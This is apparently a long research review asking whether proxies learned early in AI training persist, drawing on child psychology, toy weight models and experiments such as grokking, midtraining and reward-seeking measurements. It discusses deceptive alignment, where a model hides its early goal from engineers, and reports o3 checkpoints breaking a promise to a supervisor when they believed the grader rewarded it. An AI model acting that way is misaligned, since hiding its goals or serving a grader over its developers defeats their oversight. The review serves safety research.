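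Carlsmith guesses that the order of learning matters in AI training, because gradient descent has to build a model step by step. Evolution also has to build step by step, which may be why animals haven't evolved wheels. But a large network has so many weights that some series of small improvements may nearly always lead from a worse solution to a better one.

### Would the surviving goal still be the early one?

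If a proxy forms before the model understands its training, the model will pursue it openly, and engineers can train it out. Carlsmith thinks this gives them a real opportunity, but they may not think of every proxy that needs testing or notice when the model begins to understand its situation.

A model's goal may not crystallise even after the model starts to protect it. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Even if the altruist always stacks as well as possible, they could end up loving neat rows of bricks and caring less about other people. The habits of attention and taste that make someone good at stacking overlap with what they value. If a model's skills and goals overlap in the same way, training that improves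 the skills will also change the goals.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who also works on AI risk, with a different objection. If a model that wants paperclips and a model that wants staples perform equally well in training, nothing holds the paperclip goal in place, and it could drift into the staple goal. Hubinger and Grace both start from the fact that the content of the goal no longer affects performance, but Hubinger concludes that the goal will stay the same, while Grace concludes that it may change. If Grace is right, a model could go on deceiving its engineers long after other goals had replaced its early proxy.

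### When understanding comes before goals

Hubinger's argument depends on the proxies forming before the model understands what its engineers want. In a language model, the order may be reversed. Engineers first train it to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it concepts such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and then fine-tune it to act as an assistant. If the model has no strong goals when fine-tuning begins, training may more easily link its behaviour to a concept it already has than build a separate proxy.

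A model's concept of what its engineers want will be imperfect at first, but this needn't lead to deception. To deceive them, the model has to represent what they want separately from what it pursues. If its goal is its own flawed concept of what they want, it has no better concept it could follow to hide the flawed one. When the flaw causes a mistake, training corrects the concept, which also improves the goal.

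A model can have a concept without acting on it. For example, a model that has read enough fiction can represent what a thief wants. Fine-tuning has to connect the right concept to the model's behaviour, and the feedback may be biased. If raters like flattery, "say what raters like" fits their ratings better than "be helpful and honest", and the model already has both concepts. Carlsmith adds that a model trained on so much text may be close to understanding its own situation, which would leave engineers little time to correct its goals before it could start to hide them.

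Research on intuitive theories can't show what happens when people learn the scientific theory before the intuitive one, because nobody learns about metabolism before noticing that animals move.

### Shard theory and early values that last

The researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think engineers could make use of early learning. In their shard theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, become stronger and more general.

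*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) applies this to AI in a story whose details Turner admits are made up. Engineers reward a robot for approaching diamonds, and it learns something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". They then set it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, which also end with a reward near a diamond. The robot learns more sophisticated concepts, but the diamond rule already earns the reward, so little error remains that would cause training to replace it. Eventually the robot understands its own training well enough to protect the rule from change.

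In Turner's story, the diamond rule lasts partly because it comes early and partly because rewards keep strengthening it. Reinforcement is also one possible explanation for why intuitive theories last. A bad proxy that kept earning rewards would presumably survive in the same way, so the story is reassuring only if engineers get the early rule right.

Nate Soares, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, sees no reason why an AI that reflected on its mixture of shards would settle on diamonds in particular. Turner answers that an AI governed mainly by its diamond shard would foresee that losing that shard would mean fewer diamonds, so it would avoid changes that weakened it. This assumes that the diamond shard still governs the AI when the reflection starts.

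Early values could also survive in an altered form. Richard Ngo suggests in *Value systematization* that an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Students do something similar with a belief when they turn a "force of movement" into momentum. Neither replacement nor coexistence describes this kind of change well.

### How explicit is the comparison with children?

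Shard theorists compare people with AI systems. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, says that the theory makes predictions about both. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that human learning, like deep learning, works mainly by reducing errors and following reward signals, but also warned that deep learning is very hard to reason about by analogy. The comparison is about how rewards form values, so it doesn't cover what happens to a child's theory of life after a biology lesson.

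Other comparisons are closer to child development but make different points:

- Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, argue that language models lack the core knowledge on which people build later skills. Their concern is something missing at the start, not something old that survives.
- *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that an AI brought up like a human child need not turn out alien.
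- Neupiphany's *Kids Can Change Their Minds. Can AI?* does discuss children's naive theories. But it likens revising them to a language model correcting its answer when someone asks it to think step by step, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Some writers have also argued from infants' attachment to their caregivers, and from the early years that adults can't remember, that engineers should shape a model's character early. None of these arguments uses the survival of intuitive theories in adults to predict what will happen to early proxies. Anyone who wants to make that prediction needs four premises:

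1. The early and later contents are rivals.
2. Both stay stored after the later learning.
3. The later one normally governs behaviour.
4. The earlier one returns under some condition.

### Are the contents rivals?

The movement theory of life and the biological one conflict because they imply different answers to the same question, such as whether the sun is alive. "Run right" and "get the coin" also conflict whenever the coin is on the left. But Hubinger's deceptive model has an accurate belief about what its engineers want and a different goal of its own, and a belief and a goal needn't conflict, just as a burglar can know the law and still steal. Learning more about its engineers therefore gives the model no reason to stop pursuing coins, whereas learning biology gives people a reason to stop thinking that the sun is alive.

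Many early proxies may be reflexes rather than goals. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, describes a network early in training as having reflexes, such as completing "Pleased to meet" with "you". The human evidence on old key presses is probably a better guide to these reflexes than the evidence on intuitive theories of life or matter.

### Do both stay stored?

Teachers can't stop everyday experience from reinforcing intuitive theories. Engineers have much more control over a model's training, and can fill the later stages with levels where running to the right fails. They usually leave a released model's weights fixed until the next round of training, so daily use neither strengthens nor weakens the proxy.

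Gradient descent can also alter every weight in a network, while a teacher can only change a pupil's brain indirectly, by talking and showing. Brains may become harder to change, too. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a shift from a flexible but inefficient brain to an efficient but less flexible one, and says that AI researchers haven't typically designed their systems this way. These differences suggest that a proxy should be easier to erase than a childhood theory, but gradient descent may not change a proxy that has stopped causing mistakes.

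Suppose an agent chooses its direction by combining two influences, "run right" with strength *r* and "run towards the coin" with strength *c*. It starts with *r* = 1 and *c* = 0. The total pull towards the coin is *c* + *r* when the coin is on the right and *c* − *r* when it is on the left. Each mistake in fine-tuning moves a little strength from *r* to *c*.

If the engineers train for a pull of exactly 1 in every level, the changes continue until *r* = 0 and *c* = 1, and the proxy is gone. If they stop as soon as the agent always runs toward the coin, it could end up with *r* = 0.49 and *c* = 0.51. It would then collect every coin but keep almost half of its old proxy.

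Real training often falls between these cases. Agents usually choose actions with some randomness, so they keep making occasional mistakes, which weaken the proxy further. Engineers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If it shrank an unused proxy's weights by 0.01% a step, less than 1% of their original size would remain after 50,000 steps. But weight decay wouldn't remove a proxy whose weights also did something useful, because training would keep restoring them.

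### Does the later content govern?

People may have a separate system for suppressing one idea or switching to another, although the evidence that they use it on intuitive theories is mixed. Engineers don't normally build such a system into a network. In the example, the agent runs towards the coin only because the influence towards the coin is slightly stronger than the competing one, as in the race account of human answers. A network could learn something like a switch if a cue during training reliably showed which rule would earn the reward.

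A deceptive model would still be pursuing its early goal, and it would do what it knew the engineers wanted because that served the goal. Adults who say that the sun isn't alive, by contrast, don't say so to protect a belief that it is.

### What would bring the earlier content back?

The agent with *r* = 0.49 and *c* = 0.51 would easily return to its proxy. Anything that weakened *c* by 5% would reduce it to about 0.48, below *r*, and the agent would again run right when the coin was on the left. Damage to the network might do this, or a shortage of computation, if the newer rule needs more of it. This is the closest parallel to a hurried adult or a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

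A change of situation could have the same effect without weakening anything. Turner suggests that a diamond shard might govern an AI during training, but that the situations it meets after release might activate a power-seeking shard more strongly. Similarly, a rat's fear of a tone can return when the rat leaves the place where it learned that the tone was safe.

A deceptive model would return to its early goal because it had worked out that nobody could correct it any longer. This takes planning and accurate knowledge, whereas people seem to fall back on old ideas when they have too little time to think. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure in training to make scheming less likely, since a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave and when to stop behaving. Time pressure might therefore bring out an old reflex while making it harder for a model to carry out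 a plan to deceive.

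## Do neural networks keep what they learned early?

Later training might erase an early proxy, weaken it, or leave it stored but inactive. The outcome depends largely on whether the new data include examples that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A model with only two weights can show why.

### An illustration with two weights

This example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a model makes predictions from two features, each multiplied by a weight:

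prediction = *p* × proxy + *q* × true feature

The right answer is always the true feature itself. But the early training data contained only the proxy, so the model learned to rely on it completely (*p* = 1, *q* = 0). The new data contain both features. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, where 1 means that they always agree. Gradient descent on half the average squared error changes the weights at these rates:

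d*p*/d*t* = *ρ*(1 − *q*) − *p*

d*q*/d*t* = (1 − *q*) − *ρp*

The two rates add up to (1 + *ρ*)(1 − *p* − *q*). The weights start with a sum of 1, so this is zero and their sum never changes. We can therefore replace 1 − *q* with *p* in the first equation, which gives d*p*/d*t* = −(1 − *ρ*)*p*, and so

*p* = exp(−(1 − *ρ*)*t*)

Whatever the proxy loses, the true feature gains.

| Correlation between proxy and true feature | Average squared error at the start | Time for the proxy's weight to halve |
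|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 35 |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps, so the proxy's weight takes about 350 steps to halve at a correlation of 0.8 and 3,500 at 0.98. At a correlation of 1, the model makes no errors, so gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. This was roughly the case for the agent whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels brought the correlation below 1, which may be why it helped so much.

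Weight decay changes the result at a correlation of 1. If it shrinks each weight at a rate *λ*, the difference between the two weights shrinks as exp(−*λt*), while their sum stays close to 1. Both weights end up at 1/(2 + *λ*), just under a half, because weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, and two weights of a half incur a smaller penalty (¼ + ¼) than one weight of 1. The model would reach the same point if it had first relied on the true feature. Weight decay therefore removes the effect of learning the proxy first, but the model still relies on the proxy for half its answer.

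Weight decay can even preserve a proxy that would otherwise disappear. At a correlation of 0.98, the proxy's weight eventually falls to zero without weight decay, but with *λ* = 0.01 it settles at about 0.16. Relying slightly on the proxy lets the model use smaller weights with very little loss of accuracy.

Weight decay favours the true feature if that feature needs less weight to produce the same output. Suppose the two features always agree, but the true feature's signal is three times as large, so it needs only a third of the weight. With slight weight decay, the model will eventually take about 90% of its answer from the true feature and 10% from the proxy.

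Real networks are much more complicated, and early learning can make their weights harder to change, as in Ellis and Lambon Ralph's simulations. But how long a proxy persists should still depend on whether later data include cases where the proxy and the goal differ.

### Early solutions that disappear

The best-known example of a network dropping its first solution is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later, with no change in the training, they began to get the new ones right too.

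In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network had learned its task. It was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised the training answers. Then it gradually built a general method based on trigonometry, while still relying mostly on the memorised answers. Weight decay removed the memorised answers only after the general method was in place, and at that point the network's performance on new sums improved sharply.

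Both solutions gave the same answers on the training examples, so the data gave no reason to prefer either one. The network ended up using the general method because, like the stronger signal in the illustration, it needs less weight than storing every answer separately. But the network held both solutions for thousands of steps before that, and anyone who examined it then might have concluded that old and new solutions permanently coexist in networks. Similarly, people who seem to hold two theories may hold both only temporarily.

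Proxies for a goal can disappear too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent had to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it learned to go directly to the cheese, wherever it was.

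The corner was such a poor proxy that the agent kept losing reward by going there, so training had many errors to correct. The agent's movements show that the corner stopped governing its choices, but we can't tell from them whether a weak preference for the corner remained in the weights.

A network can also lose a strategy that still works. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers to label images. Each image came after a sequence of other images with their labels, so the network could find the right label either by copying it from a matching image in the sequence or by remembering it from earlier training. To tell which it was doing, the researchers gave it sequences with unfamiliar pairings, where only copying would work. The ability to copy appeared early and then faded as training went on.

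In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh and other colleagues examined the strategy that replaced copying. It was a hybrid in which the network remembered the label but still needed that label to appear somewhere in the sequence. The hybrid used some of the same parts of the network as copying, and copying could not emerge quickly without it. The two strategies therefore helped each other before the hybrid displaced copying. This is hard to classify as either replacement or coexistence, and looks more like diSessa's description of learning physics, in which old pieces take on new roles.

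### Old and new in the same network

Other experiments have found both a proxy and the intended feature in the same network. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and two colleagues studied networks that had learned to tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, so water was a good proxy for waterbirds. The networks did well on typical pictures but got only about 75% right on the hardest combination of bird and background.

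Kirichenko's team then retrained only the last layer, which turns the earlier layers' features into an answer. They used a small set of pictures in which the background gave no clue to the type of bird. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose to about 93%. The earlier layers must already have computed most of the features needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer had been giving the background too much weight.

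Those layers still contained information about the background, because the retraining didn't change them. So the old proxy was still available in a network that had largely stopped using it. But the researchers guaranteed this by keeping most of the network fixed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer.

Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary fine-tuning in small networks on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each network had started with. Fine-tuning could make an ability seem to disappear, but usually it only added a small set of changes, which the researchers call a wrapper, on top of it. When they trained a network further on a task that needed the old ability, the ability returned much faster than a new network could have learned it.

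This is better evidence of storage than fast relearning in rats, because Jain's team also looked inside the networks and found the old ability largely intact. It's less clear how far this applies to large language models, whose abilities nobody designed and whose later training is far longer and more varied.

### Drifting back towards earlier training

Jiaming Ji and colleagues found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that further training on other data tended to move aligned language models (those fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless) back towards the behaviour they had after pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Models with more alignment training lost the effects of that training faster at first. The tendency to move back was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

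Ji's team attribute this apparent return of an old idea to the amount of data. Further training disturbs a model's fit to a small dataset much more than its fit to a large one, and alignment datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. Because pretraining both comes first and uses far more data, the result doesn't show that coming first matters. The same problem arises with intuitive theories, which people learn early and also use every day.

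An experiment from September 2026 shows that a large amount of early training may not survive a small amount of later training that conflicts with it. This suggests that the amount of training is not all that matters.

### Early motives against a few later examples

Developers can't show a model how to behave in every situation, so some researchers have tried teaching it general principles first. In this approach, called midtraining, the model trains on documents about how it should behave before it is fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. Li and colleagues (2026) used documents about a model specification, which sets out how developers want a model to act. They found that this earlier training shaped what models learned from fine-tuning examples that could support more than one motive.

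In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such motives hold up. They invented a shipping business in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Each set contained 190 million tokens (words or parts of words). They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices. In some runs, the charter and profit favoured the same ship in every example, while in others, 2% of the examples showed a choice that went against the model's earlier training. They then tested the models on cases where the charter and profit favoured different ships.

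| Motive in early training | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that followed the early motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The ambiguous examples are like a correlation of 1 in the illustration. They fit both motives equally well, so the model's earlier training determined which one it followed. With 164 conflicting examples (2%), a model that always maximised profit would get every fine-tuning example right, while one that always followed the charter would get 2% wrong. The conflicting examples also demonstrated the same kind of choice that the model would face in the test. Both facts make it less surprising that these examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

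The last row of the table most closely matches an early proxy that engineers later try to correct. The model still chose profit nearly half the time, so the profit motive persisted better than the charter did. This may be because profit is simpler to apply. The model only has to find the cheapest option, whereas the charter has several clauses to check. More fine-tuning might have weakened the profit motive further, since a proxy fades slowly when conflicting examples are rare.

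Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven clauses out of the fine-tuning, though the documents had covered them. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed examples of models obeying the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. Early training therefore had some effect without later reinforcement, but the effect was unreliable and depended partly on examples.

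The method of later training also mattered. In another model, fine-tuning on ambiguous examples left the charter-trained version 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a comparison model. With reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of the model's own choices that earn reward, the difference was only 8 points. Both figures are for versions that answered without reasoning first. After reinforcement learning, both versions preferred profit by a small majority, even though following the charter would have earned just as much reward. The illustration doesn't predict this, because in it an early motive persists when later data fit both that motive and its rival. Reinforcement learning may have favoured profit because that rule is easier to find by trial and error.

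### Knowing about a motive and acting on it

The model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still describe it. In ordinary conversation, its replies recited the clauses and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that did follow the charter. When Baines and colleagues let a charter-trained model reason before answering, it sometimes repeated phrases from the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

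Researchers can get information out of a network even if that information doesn't affect what the network does. A physics teacher can explain impetus theory to a class without being slowed down by it, and a network may store a description of an old motive that has no influence on its choices. Information that researchers find in a network's internal activity may also go unused. Kirichenko's networks contained information about birds that the last layer largely failed to use.

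To find out whether stored information affects behaviour, researchers have to change it, or change how much it should matter, and see whether the behaviour changes. Baines and colleagues did something like this by varying the price of following the charter. The models that had seen only ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's ship as it became more expensive. After 2% of conflicting examples, the model increasingly abandoned the charter as the price rose. We would expect this if the charter still had a weak influence that a large saving could outweigh. But a model that chose only by profit might produce the same pattern if it made more mistakes when prices were close.

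### A proxy that grows during training

A proxy can come later in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward-seeking became stronger as training continued. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that, whatever its users or developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training.

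Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy follows the grader's preference over the leadership's, the model is to some extent a reward-seeker.

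Researchers tested checkpoints (copies from different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
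|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward. If engineers had tested it only in situations where it predicted a reward for honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the checkpoints' preference between the two changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

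Later checkpoints may also have been better at applying what the documents had taught them. A model that slightly favours the grader will show a larger gap if it recalls the grader's preferences more often, while a model with no preference between users and leadership will show no gap, however well it recalls both. Better recall could therefore explain part of the trend even if the model's preference for the grader stayed the same.

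The method seems to measure roughly what it should. The researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model showed the largest gaps in favour of the party it was trained to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, adds a comparison with two models that another group had trained to cheat for reward. In one, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The other cheated less thoroughly, and its gap grew far less.

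Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

The early checkpoint of o3 depended less on the grader than the model did later in training. We would expect the opposite if proxies were mainly left over from early training. Reward-seeking at least partly replaced whatever had first governed the model's honesty.

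### Why a proxy might spread, and why it might be missed

A behaviour can become more common in reinforcement learning even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a simple simulated learner that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions also had a trait that correlated with quality to varying degrees. The trait spread when it correlated positively with reward and declined when the correlation was negative.

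In the simplest version of this process, each action becomes more common in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a fraction *f* of the model's attempts show a trait, and those attempts earn *d* more reward on average than the others, then *f* grows at the rate

*f*(1 − *f*)*d*

Suppose the trait is thinking about the grader, which raises the average reward by 0.1. If half of all attempts show the trait, its frequency grows at a rate of 0.025. If 1% show it, the rate is about 0.001, and if none do, the rate is zero.

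If a model never acts on an early proxy during reinforcement learning, that training can neither reward nor penalise the proxy. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a mouse's learned association between a tone and sugar similarly survived a long period without rewards. Training a network on other behaviour may still disrupt the proxy by changing weights that the two share, but nothing in the training specifically removes it.

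Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences works well in many environments. Varied training could add to this advantage. If a model's 10,000 practice attempts are split evenly among 10 environments, a skill that is useful in only one of them gets 1,000 attempts, and with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A habit of working out the grader's preferences can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

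Varied training is the usual remedy for a proxy like running to the right, because it produces levels where the proxy fails. It may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well in every environment, so no environment separates the proxy from the reward. Engineers could include cases where the grader rewards something they don't want, but training on them would strengthen reward-seeking further. They would have to correct the grader's mistakes first, and a model that follows the grader would still get full marks from the corrected one.

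## Do a model's early answers return when it has less computation?

Much of the evidence that old ideas survive in people comes from limiting their time to answer. A time limit doesn't affect a language model in the same way, because a transformer passes its input through the same fixed stack of layers to produce each token, easy or hard. Urgent wording in a prompt doesn't act as a deadline either. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that such wording made nearly all the models tested write shorter answers. Their accuracy barely changed on two easier sets of questions, and five of six models became more accurate on a hard set.

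Researchers have to cut a model's computation to give it something like a deadline. They can read a provisional answer from an intermediate layer, or they can limit how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

### Answers from the middle layers

Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers, and a final step converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. With a method called the logit lens, researchers apply the final step after an earlier layer to see what the model would answer if the remaining layers changed nothing.

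Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used it on 18 language models. One task was to name capital cities. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is far bigger and better known, so it is a tempting wrong answer. At each layer they calculated

log [P(Springfield) / P(Chicago)]

which is negative when Chicago is ahead. If the value falls to −2 in the middle layers, Chicago is about seven times as likely as Springfield at that point. If it then rises to 3 at the output, Springfield finishes about 20 times as likely as Chicago.

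OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, showed this kind of reversal on questions about capitals where another city was a tempting answer. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city throughout, while Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the capital throughout. Across the models, reversals were also larger for unusual animals, such as whales, which are mammals but look like fish. They were not larger for logic problems with a tempting wrong answer, or for sentences about people whose gender didn't fit the stereotype of their job.

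Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people, who had typed the names of capitals or moved a mouse to choose an animal's category. In many cases, the way a model's answer changed across layers helped predict people's errors and response times, even after the researchers accounted for the model's final output. But many of the individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models weren't always better predictors.

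A related pattern appears in how people read. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used each layer of 21 language models to estimate how unexpected each word in a text was, then tested how well these estimates predicted 15 sets of human reading data. In general, earlier layers better predicted fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while later layers better predicted slower ones, such as a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

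The clearest comparison uses one collection of stories that people read in two ways. When people pressed a button to reveal each word, the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of their reading times about three times as much as the last fifth. When people chose each word from two options, which takes longer, the last fifth improved predictions 4 to 20 times as much as the first, depending on how the researchers decoded the layers.

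Kuribayashi and colleagues think early layers fit quick reading because they use less context. The early layers' predictions resemble those of a model that looks only at the previous word. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later work by Kuribayashi and others in which early layers better captured natural reading, while later layers better captured the difficulty of complicated sentences.

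A model's middle layers sometimes give a better answer than its final layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, showed models a few worked examples before each question, sometimes with false answers. In the early layers, the models behaved much the same whether the examples were true or false. Beyond a certain layer, the false examples made them less and less accurate, apparently because later parts of the network copied the false answers. When given false examples, the models would have been more accurate if they had stopped at an earlier layer.

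### Less written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the user can often shorten this stage or switch it off. Doing so is more like hurrying a person than using the logit lens is, because researchers record an answer the model actually gives.

*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) found that the older model GPT-3, like many people, tended to give the tempting wrong answer to problems like the bat and ball and to trick questions like the one about Moses. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided these errors. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that ChatGPT models solved most bat-and-ball-type problems even when the researchers prevented them from reasoning step by step. Preventing this reasoning therefore didn't bring back the tempting answers, although the models'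 training data probably included similar problems.

Limiting how much a reasoning model writes can make it less accurate. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning got 72% of basic maths problems right with no token limit, when it wrote about 6,000 tokens on average, and 53% right with a limit of 1,024 tokens. But a model stopped halfway through a calculation may give any wrong answer or none, so this drop doesn't show that an older way of answering came back.

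Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, looked for particular errors instead. Four reasoning models answered 30 decision problems, each with and without a feature that biases people, such as an irrelevant number just before an estimate. If reasoning holds back an intuitive bias, the bias should grow when models reason less, but Kraishan found no reliable sign of this. The models' estimates shifted towards the irrelevant numbers, as people's do. But describing a choice in terms of gains or losses shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's.

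The limits in this experiment often failed to control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its ceiling was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling 79% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best comparison because its reasoning ranged from none to several hundred tokens. Its overall susceptibility to bias stayed flat across that range. Kraishan used only five problems for each bias, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

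In another experiment, one kind of answer did become more common after a little reasoning and then nearly disappear after more. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how models understand "some" and "or". If you hear "Some boys play", you will probably infer that not all of them do, though the sentence is literally true even if they all play. The researchers let Qwen3-8B reason about such sentences, cut its reasoning off at various points and made it answer. It drew this kind of inference 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after it had finished reasoning.

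Kou and colleagues tested 40 open models. With full reasoning, 30 of them read "some", "or" or both more literally than with short reasoning, and four read them less literally. The paper also cites research in which children accepted literally true sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" more often than adults did, and adults accepted them more often when hurried, although researchers dispute the effect of hurry. If these findings are right, time pressure makes adults read more literally, as children do, whereas short reasoning makes most of these models read less literally, as unhurried adults do.

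### Early in processing and early in training

Some evidence connects the answers that appear early in a model's processing with those it learned early in training, though the two need not be the same. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured the layer at which an image classifier settled on its final answer for each image. The images it settled in early layers tended to be ones it had learned early in training.

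*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar match in language models. The models' internal activity first separated nonsense, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, from everything else. It separated improbable events (chilling a drink using snow) from impossible ones (using fire) last, a distinction that young children also find hard. The distinctions appeared in the same order across layers, over training, and from smaller to larger models.

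Difficulty could explain both results. An easy distinction takes few layers to compute and few training steps to learn, so it will appear early both in the layers and in training, even if the network keeps nothing from its early training. The early layers' answers will also often be crude, whatever order the network learned things in, because any network has done only part of its computation by that point.

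Some early learning probably stays in the early layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that in the Pythia family of language models, the earliest layers changed very little after the first phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. But the earliest layers seem mainly to turn tokens into a basic form that later layers can use, which is very different from storing an old answer.

Proxies are also hard to trace to one part of a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of an image model was responsible for its reliance on a proxy. Earlier layers mostly helped to encode the misleading feature, and later ones lost the useful feature. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes that engineers can detect harmful proxies by watching which easy features the first layers learn early in training. Watching only those layers would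 miss the loss of the useful feature in later ones.

Language models pose a further problem because they learn from text written by people. People write far more about Chicago than about Springfield, and some of them presumably think Chicago is the state capital. This text could make a model favour Chicago in its middle layers even if the model never went through a stage of answering "Chicago". Its errors would then resemble those of hurried people because it had copied what people write.

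### Following one error through training

To test this directly, researchers would find an error that a model makes early in training and later corrects, then reduce the finished model's computation and see whether the same error returns. Together, two papers from late 2026 come close to this test, because they studied the same models on the same task. In that task, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

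Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models at different points in training. For a time early in training, the models preferred "John", the repeated name. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers traced part of the error to attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that were copying the repeated name. Another head, which lowers the repeated name's score in the finished model, had barely started to do so. Putting the finished version of that head into the early model raised accuracy to 69%.

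This looks like an early idea that a later process learns to suppress. If so, disabling the suppressing head in the finished model should make it answer "John" again. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with its average, and accuracy fell only to 78%, 90% and 99% in models of three sizes. Other heads still suppressed the repeated name, but the copying heads had also changed. By the end of training they did much less harm, and in the 160-million-parameter model they had become useful. That fits diSessa's picture, in which old pieces take on new roles, better than one in which the early idea stays intact but suppressed.

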